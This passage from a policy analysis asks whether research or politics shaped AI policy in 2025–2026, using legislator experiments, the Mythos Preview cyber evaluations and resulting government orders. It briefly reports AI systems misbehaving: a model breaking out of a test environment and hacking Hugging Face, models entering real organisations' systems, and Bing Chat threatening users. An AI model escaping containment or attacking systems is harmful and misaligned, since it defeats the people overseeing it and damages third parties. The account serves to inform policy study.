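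The proposed remedy distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. According to their table, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute.

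They call the downside of extra paperwork "practically negligible", which seems too dismissive. They note elsewhere in the paper that companies have sometimes lost lawsuits because their staff had written down a danger, so a duty to write dangers down could be expensive. They are more convincing when they argue that the leading developers had already promised to do even the most burdensome things on the list.

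Developers might also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded officials. That is fair, but it assumes that evidence at least sometimes persuades officials. So the paper supports the claim that interests can delay the use of evidence, but not the stronger claim that evidence makes no difference.

### How well the precedents fit

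The similar wording of the three quotations proves little, because honest and paid sceptics would both say that the evidence is weak, and sometimes it is. The people Casper and colleagues quote as wanting more evidence include a partner at a venture capital firm, but also the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. One way to tell honest doubt from delay is to ask what evidence would be enough and whether the doubter supports collecting it. Someone who demands proof of harm but opposes incident reporting is probably trying to delay regulation. Rishi Bommasani, whose earlier agenda Casper and colleagues criticise as vague, passed this test in July 2025, when he and other scholars proposed rules that would generate evidence.

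Fossil fuels are a better precedent for AI than tobacco. By 1965, scientists had compared large numbers of smokers with non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer. No similar study of an AI catastrophe was possible in 2024, because none had happened. Climate scientists, however, predicted the damage from fossil fuels before they could detect it, and a government that waited for clear detection would have lost years in which prevention was cheaper.

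Tobacco companies were united in denying the danger of their products, whereas AI companies disagree publicly about theirs. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, while those of Nvidia and Meta played down fears of runaway AI. Some critics suspect that the companies asking for rules want to hold back their competitors. Either way, an official can't tell which side favours delay just from who works in the industry.

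Both precedents also count against the view that only politics matters. Tobacco companies would hardly have spent so much on casting doubt on the science if officials had not cared about it. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, though decades late.

### Stories and expert information

If visible failures influence officials more than studies do, a story about one person's misfortune should attract more attention than a fact sheet. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested this on American state legislators in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

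Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. Two versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Two gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The two control versions contained only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. One version of each type emphasised competition and the other emphasised ethics. The experimenters then recorded whether anyone clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

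Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases:

relative increase = (engagement with treatment − engagement with control) ÷ engagement with control

If 100 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had engaged, for instance, 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with stories. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were as effective as expert information, and they found no difference between the ethical and economic versions. They add in an LSE blog post that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more overall, as did offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law.

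The experiment gives only limited support to the view that politics and incidents decide. A good story was enough to get an office's attention, even on a technical subject, but expert information worked about as well. Clicks are also weak evidence about votes, and nobody measured whether the recipients believed what they read.

*Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, by Senninger and Seeberg, reports a Danish experiment in which local election candidates showed slightly more interest in data than in news. Four weeks before the 2021 elections, Senninger and Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 candidates a link to a report on schools or climate change. Each email highlighted one of four types of information, chosen at random.

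| Information that the email highlighted | Candidates who opened the report |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the problem | 26.9% |
| Public opinion | 26.5% |
| What rival parties were saying | about 24.4% |
| Media coverage | about 23.2% |

Senninger and Seeberg had expected rivals' positions to attract candidates most. The difference between candidates' interest in statistics and in rivals' positions could be chance, but the difference between statistics and media coverage probably is not. Candidates wanted to know about the problem even during a campaign, but they were just as keen to know what voters thought, so the table is also consistent with the view that elections drive politicians.

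Some legislators do more than open an email. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a southern US legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random, so that he could compare each legislator's positions on bills he had and had not briefed them on. The centre presents his work as an optimistic account of how lawmakers use information. Most of those bills were presumably less contentious than a law on frontier models would be.

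Experts' influence may depend heavily on how contentious an issue is. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. In those years neither party had a settled position on AI, and legislators of both parties tended to defer to non-partisan experts. Agreement became harder as lobbying became better organised, as AI became attached to subjects the parties already fought over, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Only about 2% of the offices contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are the better evidence. They suggest that experts have the best chance of influencing legislators while an issue is new, and that politics decides more of the outcome as the issue ages.

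Public pressure seems to have mattered less than expected in the early years. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million tweets about AI from the public with tweets by members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Congress tended to follow when the public paid more attention to AI, but not when the public was discussing ethics. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, concluded that experts still mostly drove the American agenda. Voters had little reason to care about AI at the time but had much more by 2026.

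### 2025: more evidence, less caution

Evidence of AI risk was growing in the winter of 2024–25. Apollo Research had just published its tests of deceptive behaviour, and the first full edition of the international review led by Yoshua Bengio came out in January. If research on risk guided policy in any simple way, governments should have become more careful.

President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety soon after taking office in January 2025. He had promised to do so during his campaign, so no finding from that month could have caused it. In February the third AI summit, in Paris, concentrated on economic opportunities. The American vice president, JD Vance, complained there about "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Soon afterwards the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute,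 which dropped its plan to study bias. A few months later the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. In June the leaders of the G7 countries issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

Kraus attributes this mostly to the new American administration, which saw rules as an obstacle in a race with China. Some Republicans also thought "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. But France had planned the Paris summit before Trump won, and companies everywhere were lobbying against strict rules. Even Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, who had signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024, now supported a federal ban on such laws.

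Officials also had evidence of AI's benefits. AI products were making money, and studies suggested that they helped people at work. This evidence had grown along with the evidence of risks, so a minister who became keener on AI in 2025 might have been responding to it. That partly supports the view that policy was based on evidence, though it doesn't explain a revocation that Trump had planned in advance.

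The turn also had limits. Several of the institutes continued to test models together, and work on the international review went on. The EU published its code of practice that July, and California passed SB 53 in September. Politics changed the summits, the institutes' names and the American executive order within months, but had much less effect on institutions that already had staff, a budget and a legal basis. Britain is perhaps the most informative case, because the government kept the research on security and dropped the research on bias. Politicians there decided what evidence would be produced, which has a more lasting effect than ignoring a report.

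### July to September 2026: the same incidents, different reactions

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic reported more cases in which their models had got into real organisations' systems. On this view, visible failures like these should change officials' minds where research had not.

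On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and governments to slow AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with his concerns. Trump first responded publicly two days later, writing that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects. But his administration had issued its own AI rules in June, after a reversal that spring, so it had treated some risks as real.

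President Trump had reasons to dislike the warnings. In January 2025 he had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure, and The New Republic reports that he had bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in technology companies with AI projects. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that rushed rules would let China win.

Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed an accord with the heads of the main AI companies. The executives agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials in Trump's administration had long distrusted the groups best placed to do such audits, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments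 "pseudoscience".

A study probably didn't change Trump's mind in those two weeks. Eastland links the shift to the congressional elections in November. In a poll taken between 17 and 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*. Campaigners had also found the July incident useful in appealing to voters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups of conservative and liberal voters both responded well to a story that began with jobs and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face incident and ended with future catastrophes.

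This is good evidence for the view, with two reservations. First, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, so Trump may have been reacting to more than polls. Second, researchers had argued for years for outside evaluation, the accord's remedy, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised it. Politics can explain why Trump accepted audits in September, but it doesn't explain why audits were what was proposed. He also hadn't become much more cautious about AI in general. On the morning he signed, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

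The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, reacted very differently to the same incidents. After the July incident, a policy analyst wrote in the *Daily Mail* that the Bank's defences were weaker than Hugging Face's. Bailey rejected that claim but agreed that the public should be concerned about the wider risk, according to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, he pointed out that the Bank had already called for countries to coordinate the testing of frontier models before wider release. So the incident led him to write the letter, but he already held this position.

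At the end of August, the governor of the Bank of England warned the G20 countries that AI risks "will not respect national borders" and that many of them had no procedure for the release of a frontier model (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). On 30 September he argued that governments should test and understand powerful systems, and learn from incidents and near misses, before regulating them (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). In a later interview with Politico, he still put testing and access to models first and said that regulation might follow.

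Within two days, President Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, and Bailey, a central banker who took it seriously, both supported outside testing, and neither asked for binding rules. Anyone who looked only at their policies might have thought they agreed about the danger. Their jobs partly explain why their beliefs differed. Bailey is responsible for financial stability and is not elected, while Trump had an election in five weeks and a large stake in the industry's growth.

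### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some advocates of AI safety therefore argue that the main obstacle is now a lack of political will, and that the field should shift people and money from research to persuading officials. In their experience, many senior officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. One meeting rarely changes anyone's mind, so the advocates want officials to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

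They also point out that governments have not adopted some cheap, well-understood measures, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check every order for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended such checks for years, and the US government mentioned them in its AI plan, but they were still not compulsory by mid-2026, so another study of the danger would probably add little.

This argument is convincing for DNA orders, where people know what to do, but less so for frontier models. Auditors working under the September accord will need tests that show whether a model is safe, and researchers still disagree about how to build them. Even a government with the political will to regulate could easily require a test that every model passes. The people who make this argument also often run advocacy groups and would benefit if donors believed it.

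Research funding also depends on political will. Britain gave AISI £240 million in 2025, while the equivalent American agency gets about $10 million a year, according to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint. If American officials became more worried, one of their first steps could be to hire more testers. An official who adopts a recommendation without understanding the reason for it is likely to drop it once it becomes inconvenient, so persuasion that leaves out the research may not last.

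### Why incidents need interpretation

Advocates mostly reject waiting for a disaster to persuade people. The same events can be explained in different ways, as they were in September 2026. The *Daily Mail* writer blamed weak defences at British institutions. Amodei warned that humans could lose control of AI systems. Sacks treated the matter as the companies' own problem. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Sacks telling the companies to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic" when they faced huge liability for any damage. Each explanation leads to a different policy: better security at banks and hospitals, limits on development, or nothing beyond existing liability law.

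Earlier research can help officials choose among such explanations. In July Bailey also wrote to the MP Meg Hillier about the risk to banks. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* cites AISI's April evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and explains that the skills a model needs for long programming tasks are closely linked to those it needs to find and exploit flaws in software. Bailey wrote that models had carried out attacks on their own "in testing environments", and that criminals could "in theory" use them. He kept the conditions attached to the result, a good sign that he, or whoever drafted the letter, understood it. Without the April test, he would have had to rely on OpenAI's account or on the newspapers.

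In 2023 Bing Chat, a widely available AI system, threatened users. Journalists wrote about it, but no government seems to have changed a rule because of it. The main reason is probably that nobody was hurt. There was also no government institute to investigate, and Microsoft did not share its explanation. By 2026 a British official who heard that a model had broken out of a test could ask AISI what it meant.

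The reply is limited because research can offer an explanation without making anyone accept it. Trump's government had its own testing centre, and he still called the warnings a hoax. Such explanations seem to matter most for officials like Bailey, who have to explain a danger to others and would be embarrassed to get it wrong.

### Evidence that would count against this view

The clearest counterexample would be an official who acts on a finding before any public failure, change of government or shift in the polls. The US National Security Agency came close when it urged a faster change of encryption before the public knew of the weaknesses that AI developers had found. Protecting networks is the agency's job, so a defender of the view could argue that the finding suited its interests. But the agency had had that interest for decades, and its advice became urgent only after the finding.

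This reply also shows that the view is hard to test. Almost any decision serves somebody's interest, and a clever observer can usually identify one afterwards, so its supporters have to name the interest in advance. They can do this with the September accord. If votes were the reason for it, the White House should lose interest in audits after the November election. If officials turn the audits into law, or start asking what the auditors have found, they probably had a reason besides the election.

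Comparing governments would also help test this view. The incidents of summer 2026 made news everywhere, but only some countries had institutes that had already tested similar models. If politics and incidents decide, having such an institute should make no difference once researchers allow for how close the next election was and how large the local AI industry is. If governments with institutes consistently asked better questions, or chose measures that matched what the tests had found, research must have had some influence.

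Researchers could use Schiff and Schiff's method to test this view more directly. They could send some legislative offices a plain account of an incident, others the results of earlier tests, and others both, then track which bills the legislators support over the next year. If the test results made no difference, even when sent with the account of the incident, it would be hard to argue that officials need research to understand what has happened.

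## What changed officials' minds in spring 2026: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. Within days, finance officials in Washington, Ottawa and London were arranging to discuss it with banks. They were reacting to test results rather than an attack. Several governments heard the news in the same week, and the White House and the Bank of England had set out their thinking on AI only a few weeks earlier. That makes this the best available case for comparing the three views.

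### How officials saw AI in March

On 20 March the White House published a National Policy Framework for AI. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress on priorities such as child safety, free speech, innovation and overriding some state AI laws. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, it followed from a December 2025 executive order that asked two presidential advisers to prepare such recommendations. One was the adviser on AI and crypto, a post the venture capitalist David Sacks left in March.

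The idea that the government should examine frontier models for security reasons was older than Mythos Preview, but it was a minor item in the White House's AI policy framework, which was mainly about keeping rules light. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions national security alongside data centres and AI-enabled scams. The framework also called for agencies to have the "technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*.

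A week later the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, reviewed the risks from AI. In April 2025 it had identified four ways AI could cause trouble: decisions by banks and insurers, trading, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), members found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. They concluded that the risk was not yet systemic but could grow quickly as firms adopted more AI, and they asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets. Although cyberattacks were on its list, the committee mainly asked what financial firms would do with AI.

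In a letter that Parliament published on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic's announcement, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that its AI testing would focus on "herding", meaning that many AI traders might sell at once (CNA). The letter appears to be one that Bailey, the Bank's governor, later dated to 1 April, so it is evidence of what the Bank thought before the announcement rather than of its reaction to Mythos Preview.

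### The announcement and the first meetings

Anthropic said a user could direct Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". It gave the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the announcement, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

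A company's praise for its own product is usually weak evidence. Anthropic's claim is more believable because the company was holding back a product it could have sold, though the announcement also brought it a lot of attention.

On the same day, Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) and the Reuters report in Claims Journal both give this date, though GZERO Media puts the meeting three days later. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than the headlines suggested.

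Bessent and Powell took the warning seriously even though the administration had good reason to distrust Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were fighting over the label in court. No rule changed that day, but the Treasury secretary had begun to treat a new AI model as a possible threat to the banking system. This is conceptual use, and it came before any public failure, which counts against the view that only incidents and politics change officials' minds.

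### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two types of test. In the simpler type, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

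The harder test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

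Ten attempts is a small number. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 never finished in its own 10 attempts, but that difference could also be luck. If the two models were equally likely to finish, the chance that all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview is:

(10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 10.5%

The average number of steps is probably better evidence of an improvement, because it uses information from every attempt, including the failures.

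AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside, but that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into that failure, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the equipment. The model succeeded in a later retest.

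The tests may also have understated the model's abilities. AISI stopped each attempt on the networks after 100 million tokens, when the model was still making progress, so an attacker with a bigger budget might have got further.

### Anthropic's claim and AISI's test

AISI's results can't have caused everything that officials did in April, because some of it happened before AISI published them.

| Date | What officials did | Evidence they cited in public |
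|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve warned bank chiefs | Anthropic's account |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada met major banks | Anthropic's account |
| By 13 April | Bank of England put the model on the agenda for its meetings with banks | None |
| 14 April | Bailey warned of major cyber risks | Anthropic's account |
| 15 April | British ministers wrote to business leaders | AISI's test |
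| 21 April | Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services | AISI's test |
| 15 May | UK financial authorities issued a joint statement | None |
| 2 June | President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 | None |

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). His remark is the most surprising of the officials' responses because he credited the company, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a more cautious account of the same model the day before. It was a spoken remark, and he may not have read the evaluation yet.

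The ministers did rely on AISI. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told businesses that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. They added that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Over a year, that is the difference between an eightfold increase and one of less than threefold:

2^(12/4) = 8, but 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

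This figure is good evidence that AISI's research had reached the ministers. It isn't in the published evaluation, so the ministers probably got it from the institute, which belongs to Kendall's department. But they did not mention that the doubling applied only to the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, or that the evaluation had no defenders.

The letter is unusually clear about a changed belief. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that serious cyberattacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was "now shifting". Yet they openly gave the same advice as before: discuss cyber risk at board level, get the government's basic security certificate, and follow the NCSC. They also mentioned a cybersecurity bill that was already before Parliament, so the test helped to justify a policy they already had.

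Ofcom, the communications regulator, interpreted the same evaluation differently. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) says AISI found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. Both descriptions have some basis, since AISI reported continued improvement on the simpler tasks and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. Ofcom also told companies to follow their existing duties and the NCSC's advice. If "substantially" and "incrementally" lead to the same instructions, the exact size of the improvement probably didn't matter much to the decision.

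It seems likely that Anthropic's claim was enough to cause the initial alarm, and that AISI's test gave British officials a reason to repeat the warning with the government's own authority. But AISI had the model before 13 April and may have told colleagues what it was finding, so the Bank's plans could have been based on AISI's unpublished results as well as on Anthropic's announcement.

### Britain: a new threat under old rules

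On 22 April, a group of large financial firms and public authorities convened by the Bank of England announced that the sector was "prepared" for the risks from frontier AI (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)), though banks have an obvious interest in saying so.

On 15 May, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank and the Treasury sounded more worried. They wrote in a joint statement that current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber security, and doing it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the danger, fix more flaws, faster, check their suppliers' software, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

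The claim about skilled practitioners goes further than AISI's April results. Taking over a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model beats a skilled person, because AISI did not report how often people succeed. The authorities may have had other evidence by then, including AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they did not cite any.

According to a footnote, the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations" and only brings existing messages together. The authorities had redefined the threat without changing the rules, so this case is a strong counterexample to the view that research supplies the content of rules.

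But a change in understanding can make an old rule stricter. British supervisors expect financial firms to withstand disruption that is "severe but plausible". Suppose a bank has planned for an attack on one supplier, with two days to install a fix. If its supervisor comes to believe that attackers could plausibly hit three suppliers in an afternoon, the plan is no longer good enough, even though the rule's wording is the same. Bailey made this argument in his July letter to the MP Meg Hillier, writing that frontier AI "raises the bar" for such scenarios (Bank of England). Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) likewise told the law firm's clients that the statement clearly signalled how the FCA would expect them to interpret existing rules.

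So the footnote accurately describes the text of the rules but could mislead a bank about what it has to do. This is probably this case's best example of conceptual use with practical consequences. The size of those consequences depends on what supervisors now tell individual banks, which is confidential.

### The United States: a signing that did not happen

The US response was less orderly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went to the White House on 17 April, and officials became friendlier to the company afterwards. GZERO Media suggests they may have wanted access to the model. CISA, the main civilian cyber agency, still did not have access.

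The administration had spent more than a year removing AI rules. By early May, however, it was considering "a formal government review process" for new models before release, according to *The New York Times*, as quoted in The Week's *AI*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

The order the White House drafted was much milder. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which companies would share models with the government up to 90 days before release. The draft had no penalties and expressly ruled out licensing. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives watching, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

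People close to the events gave several explanations:

- Trump himself said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026)).
- A source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation", and that Sacks, who was still advising him, hated the order too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).
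- Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that these three persuaded the White House to stop, with help from officials in Hassett's own council. Musk publicly denied pressing for this (PYMNTS).
- Some people said that several of the invited executives could not come (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)).

When the order came back twelve days later, the main difference was that the review period had dropped from 90 days to 30. Poor attendance may have been a real problem, but it alone would have been no reason to shorten the review.

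WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials that models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump agreed on the evening of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed the next day.

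This episode is strong evidence that politics decides policy. No new finding about Mythos Preview explains why 90 days was acceptable on 20 May but not the next day, and the final number was the one companies would accept. Politics alone explains less well why the order came back. Trump and his most influential AI adviser disliked it, and dropping it would have been easy. Bessent, who had warned the banks on the day of the announcement, was among those who revived it.

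### What Executive Order 14409 does

Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about cyber defence. Agencies must strengthen their own networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The part on frontier models has three steps.

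The government develops a classified benchmark to measure models' advanced hacking abilities and sets a threshold on it. The director of the NSA, after consulting others, then decides whether a model is above the threshold. If so, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".

A developer with a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often described this as 30 days before public release, but the partners may get the model before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to forty software and infrastructure companies on 1 October and to the public in December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public release.

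In the last step, the government and the developer choose those trusted partners together, so that they can protect important systems first.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for this language, and Sacks also secured the shorter window and the voluntary design. He may have won less than this suggests, because the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* finds that the signed version "virtually mirrors" the earlier one apart from the number of days. The clause stops officials from citing this section as a legal basis for licences, but it could not stop Congress from requiring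 them.

Some of this content came from research. The idea that a government should test what a model can do, and apply special treatment above a threshold, came from the literature on dangerous capabilities. The benchmark covers only hacking, which closely fits the news about Mythos Preview. A general fear of AI would probably have led to tests for biological weapons too. Anthropic seems to have supplied a working example as well as the warning, since the trusted partners look like a copy of Project Glasswing, in which the company had already given a dangerous model to selected defenders before anyone else.

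The order does not mention Mythos Preview, AISI or any test result, and it gives no number for the threshold. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. On this reading, the order mostly extends that existing practice to more agencies, especially the NSA and the Treasury.

### Framing before and after

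The four parts of a framing make it easier to see what changed in each country.

| | Danger | Cause | Potential victims | Responsible bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, March | Bad automated decisions, unstable markets | Financial firms' own use of AI | The financial system | The Bank and the FCA |
| Bank of England, June | Attacks that move faster than repairs, and outages from rushed repairs | Progress in frontier models and their spread to attackers | Financial firms and their shared suppliers | The same bodies, with the Treasury, security agencies and foreign authorities |
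| White House, March | Harm to children, scams, conflicting state laws | Misuse of AI and badly designed rules | Families, consumers and AI companies | Mainly Congress |
| White House, June | Cyberattacks on government and infrastructure | Criminals and adversaries with advanced models | Agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |

The British change is the better documented, because the same committee wrote both documents. In March it asked how quickly banks were adopting AI. By June, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), it thought the risk depended on how fast models improved, how far their abilities spread to attackers, and how well firms adapted. On this view, even a bank that uses no AI is in danger. The committee also noted that if AI finds thousands of software flaws, firms have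 to change their software constantly, and hurried changes can cause outages even without an attack.

Bailey's letter supports this timing. He wrote that the Bank had focused on frontier AI and cyber risk "since the release" of Mythos. But the comparison exaggerates the change a little, because the March meeting was meant to review how the financial system used AI, and cyberattacks were already on its list.

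The American comparison is weaker because the March framework was a broad set of proposals for Congress, while the June order was about cyber security from the start and would naturally contain more about hackers. Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, while CSIS concluded that worries about Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's overall approach. These views can both be right, since the administration had accepted that a frontier model could be a national security problem worth examining before release but still refused to require anything of developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes continued reliance on voluntary measures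 and a shift in attention from AI safety to security.

The administration's actions were sometimes tougher than its written statements. On 30 April it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to Lee. In late May British banks still had no access to Mythos Preview, and Bailey said this seemed to be "caught up in the process" with the US administration (teiss' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). The Congressional Research Service notes that by July the government had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The government would have had little reason to take these steps if it thought the danger was invented, although its quarrel with Anthropic might partly explain them.

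Two governments with very different politics came to see frontier models as a cyber threat within a few weeks of the same announcement. This supports the view that research changes how officials define the problem. Their responses depended on their own institutions. Britain relied on supervisors who already had the powers they needed, while the White House negotiated with companies. The two cases are not fully independent, though. The Bank of England and the US Treasury jointly chair the G7's group of cyber experts, so officials in one country could easily have persuaded those in the other.

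### Other things that changed that spring

*The Verge*, quoted in *The Week*, attributes the American shift to Mythos Preview and two other causes: Sacks had lost his job as the president's AI "czar" in March, and other countries were writing their own AI rules.

For a few weeks, Sacks's departure probably let officials such as Hassett discuss government approval of models without an immediate objection from inside the White House. The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave them a specific model to discuss. Bessent called in bank chiefs to talk about it that same day, which Sacks's departure can't explain. Sacks also remained powerful enough to help stop the order in May and shorten the review in June.

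Public opinion also put pressure on the White House. Only a minority of voters saw AI positively, and the congressional elections were five months away. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, points out that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI. This may help explain why the White House felt it had to sign something, but it explains the order's content less well. Voters were worried about their jobs and about data centres raising their electricity bills. The order does nothing about either, and its classified benchmark and voluntary review were unlikely to please them.

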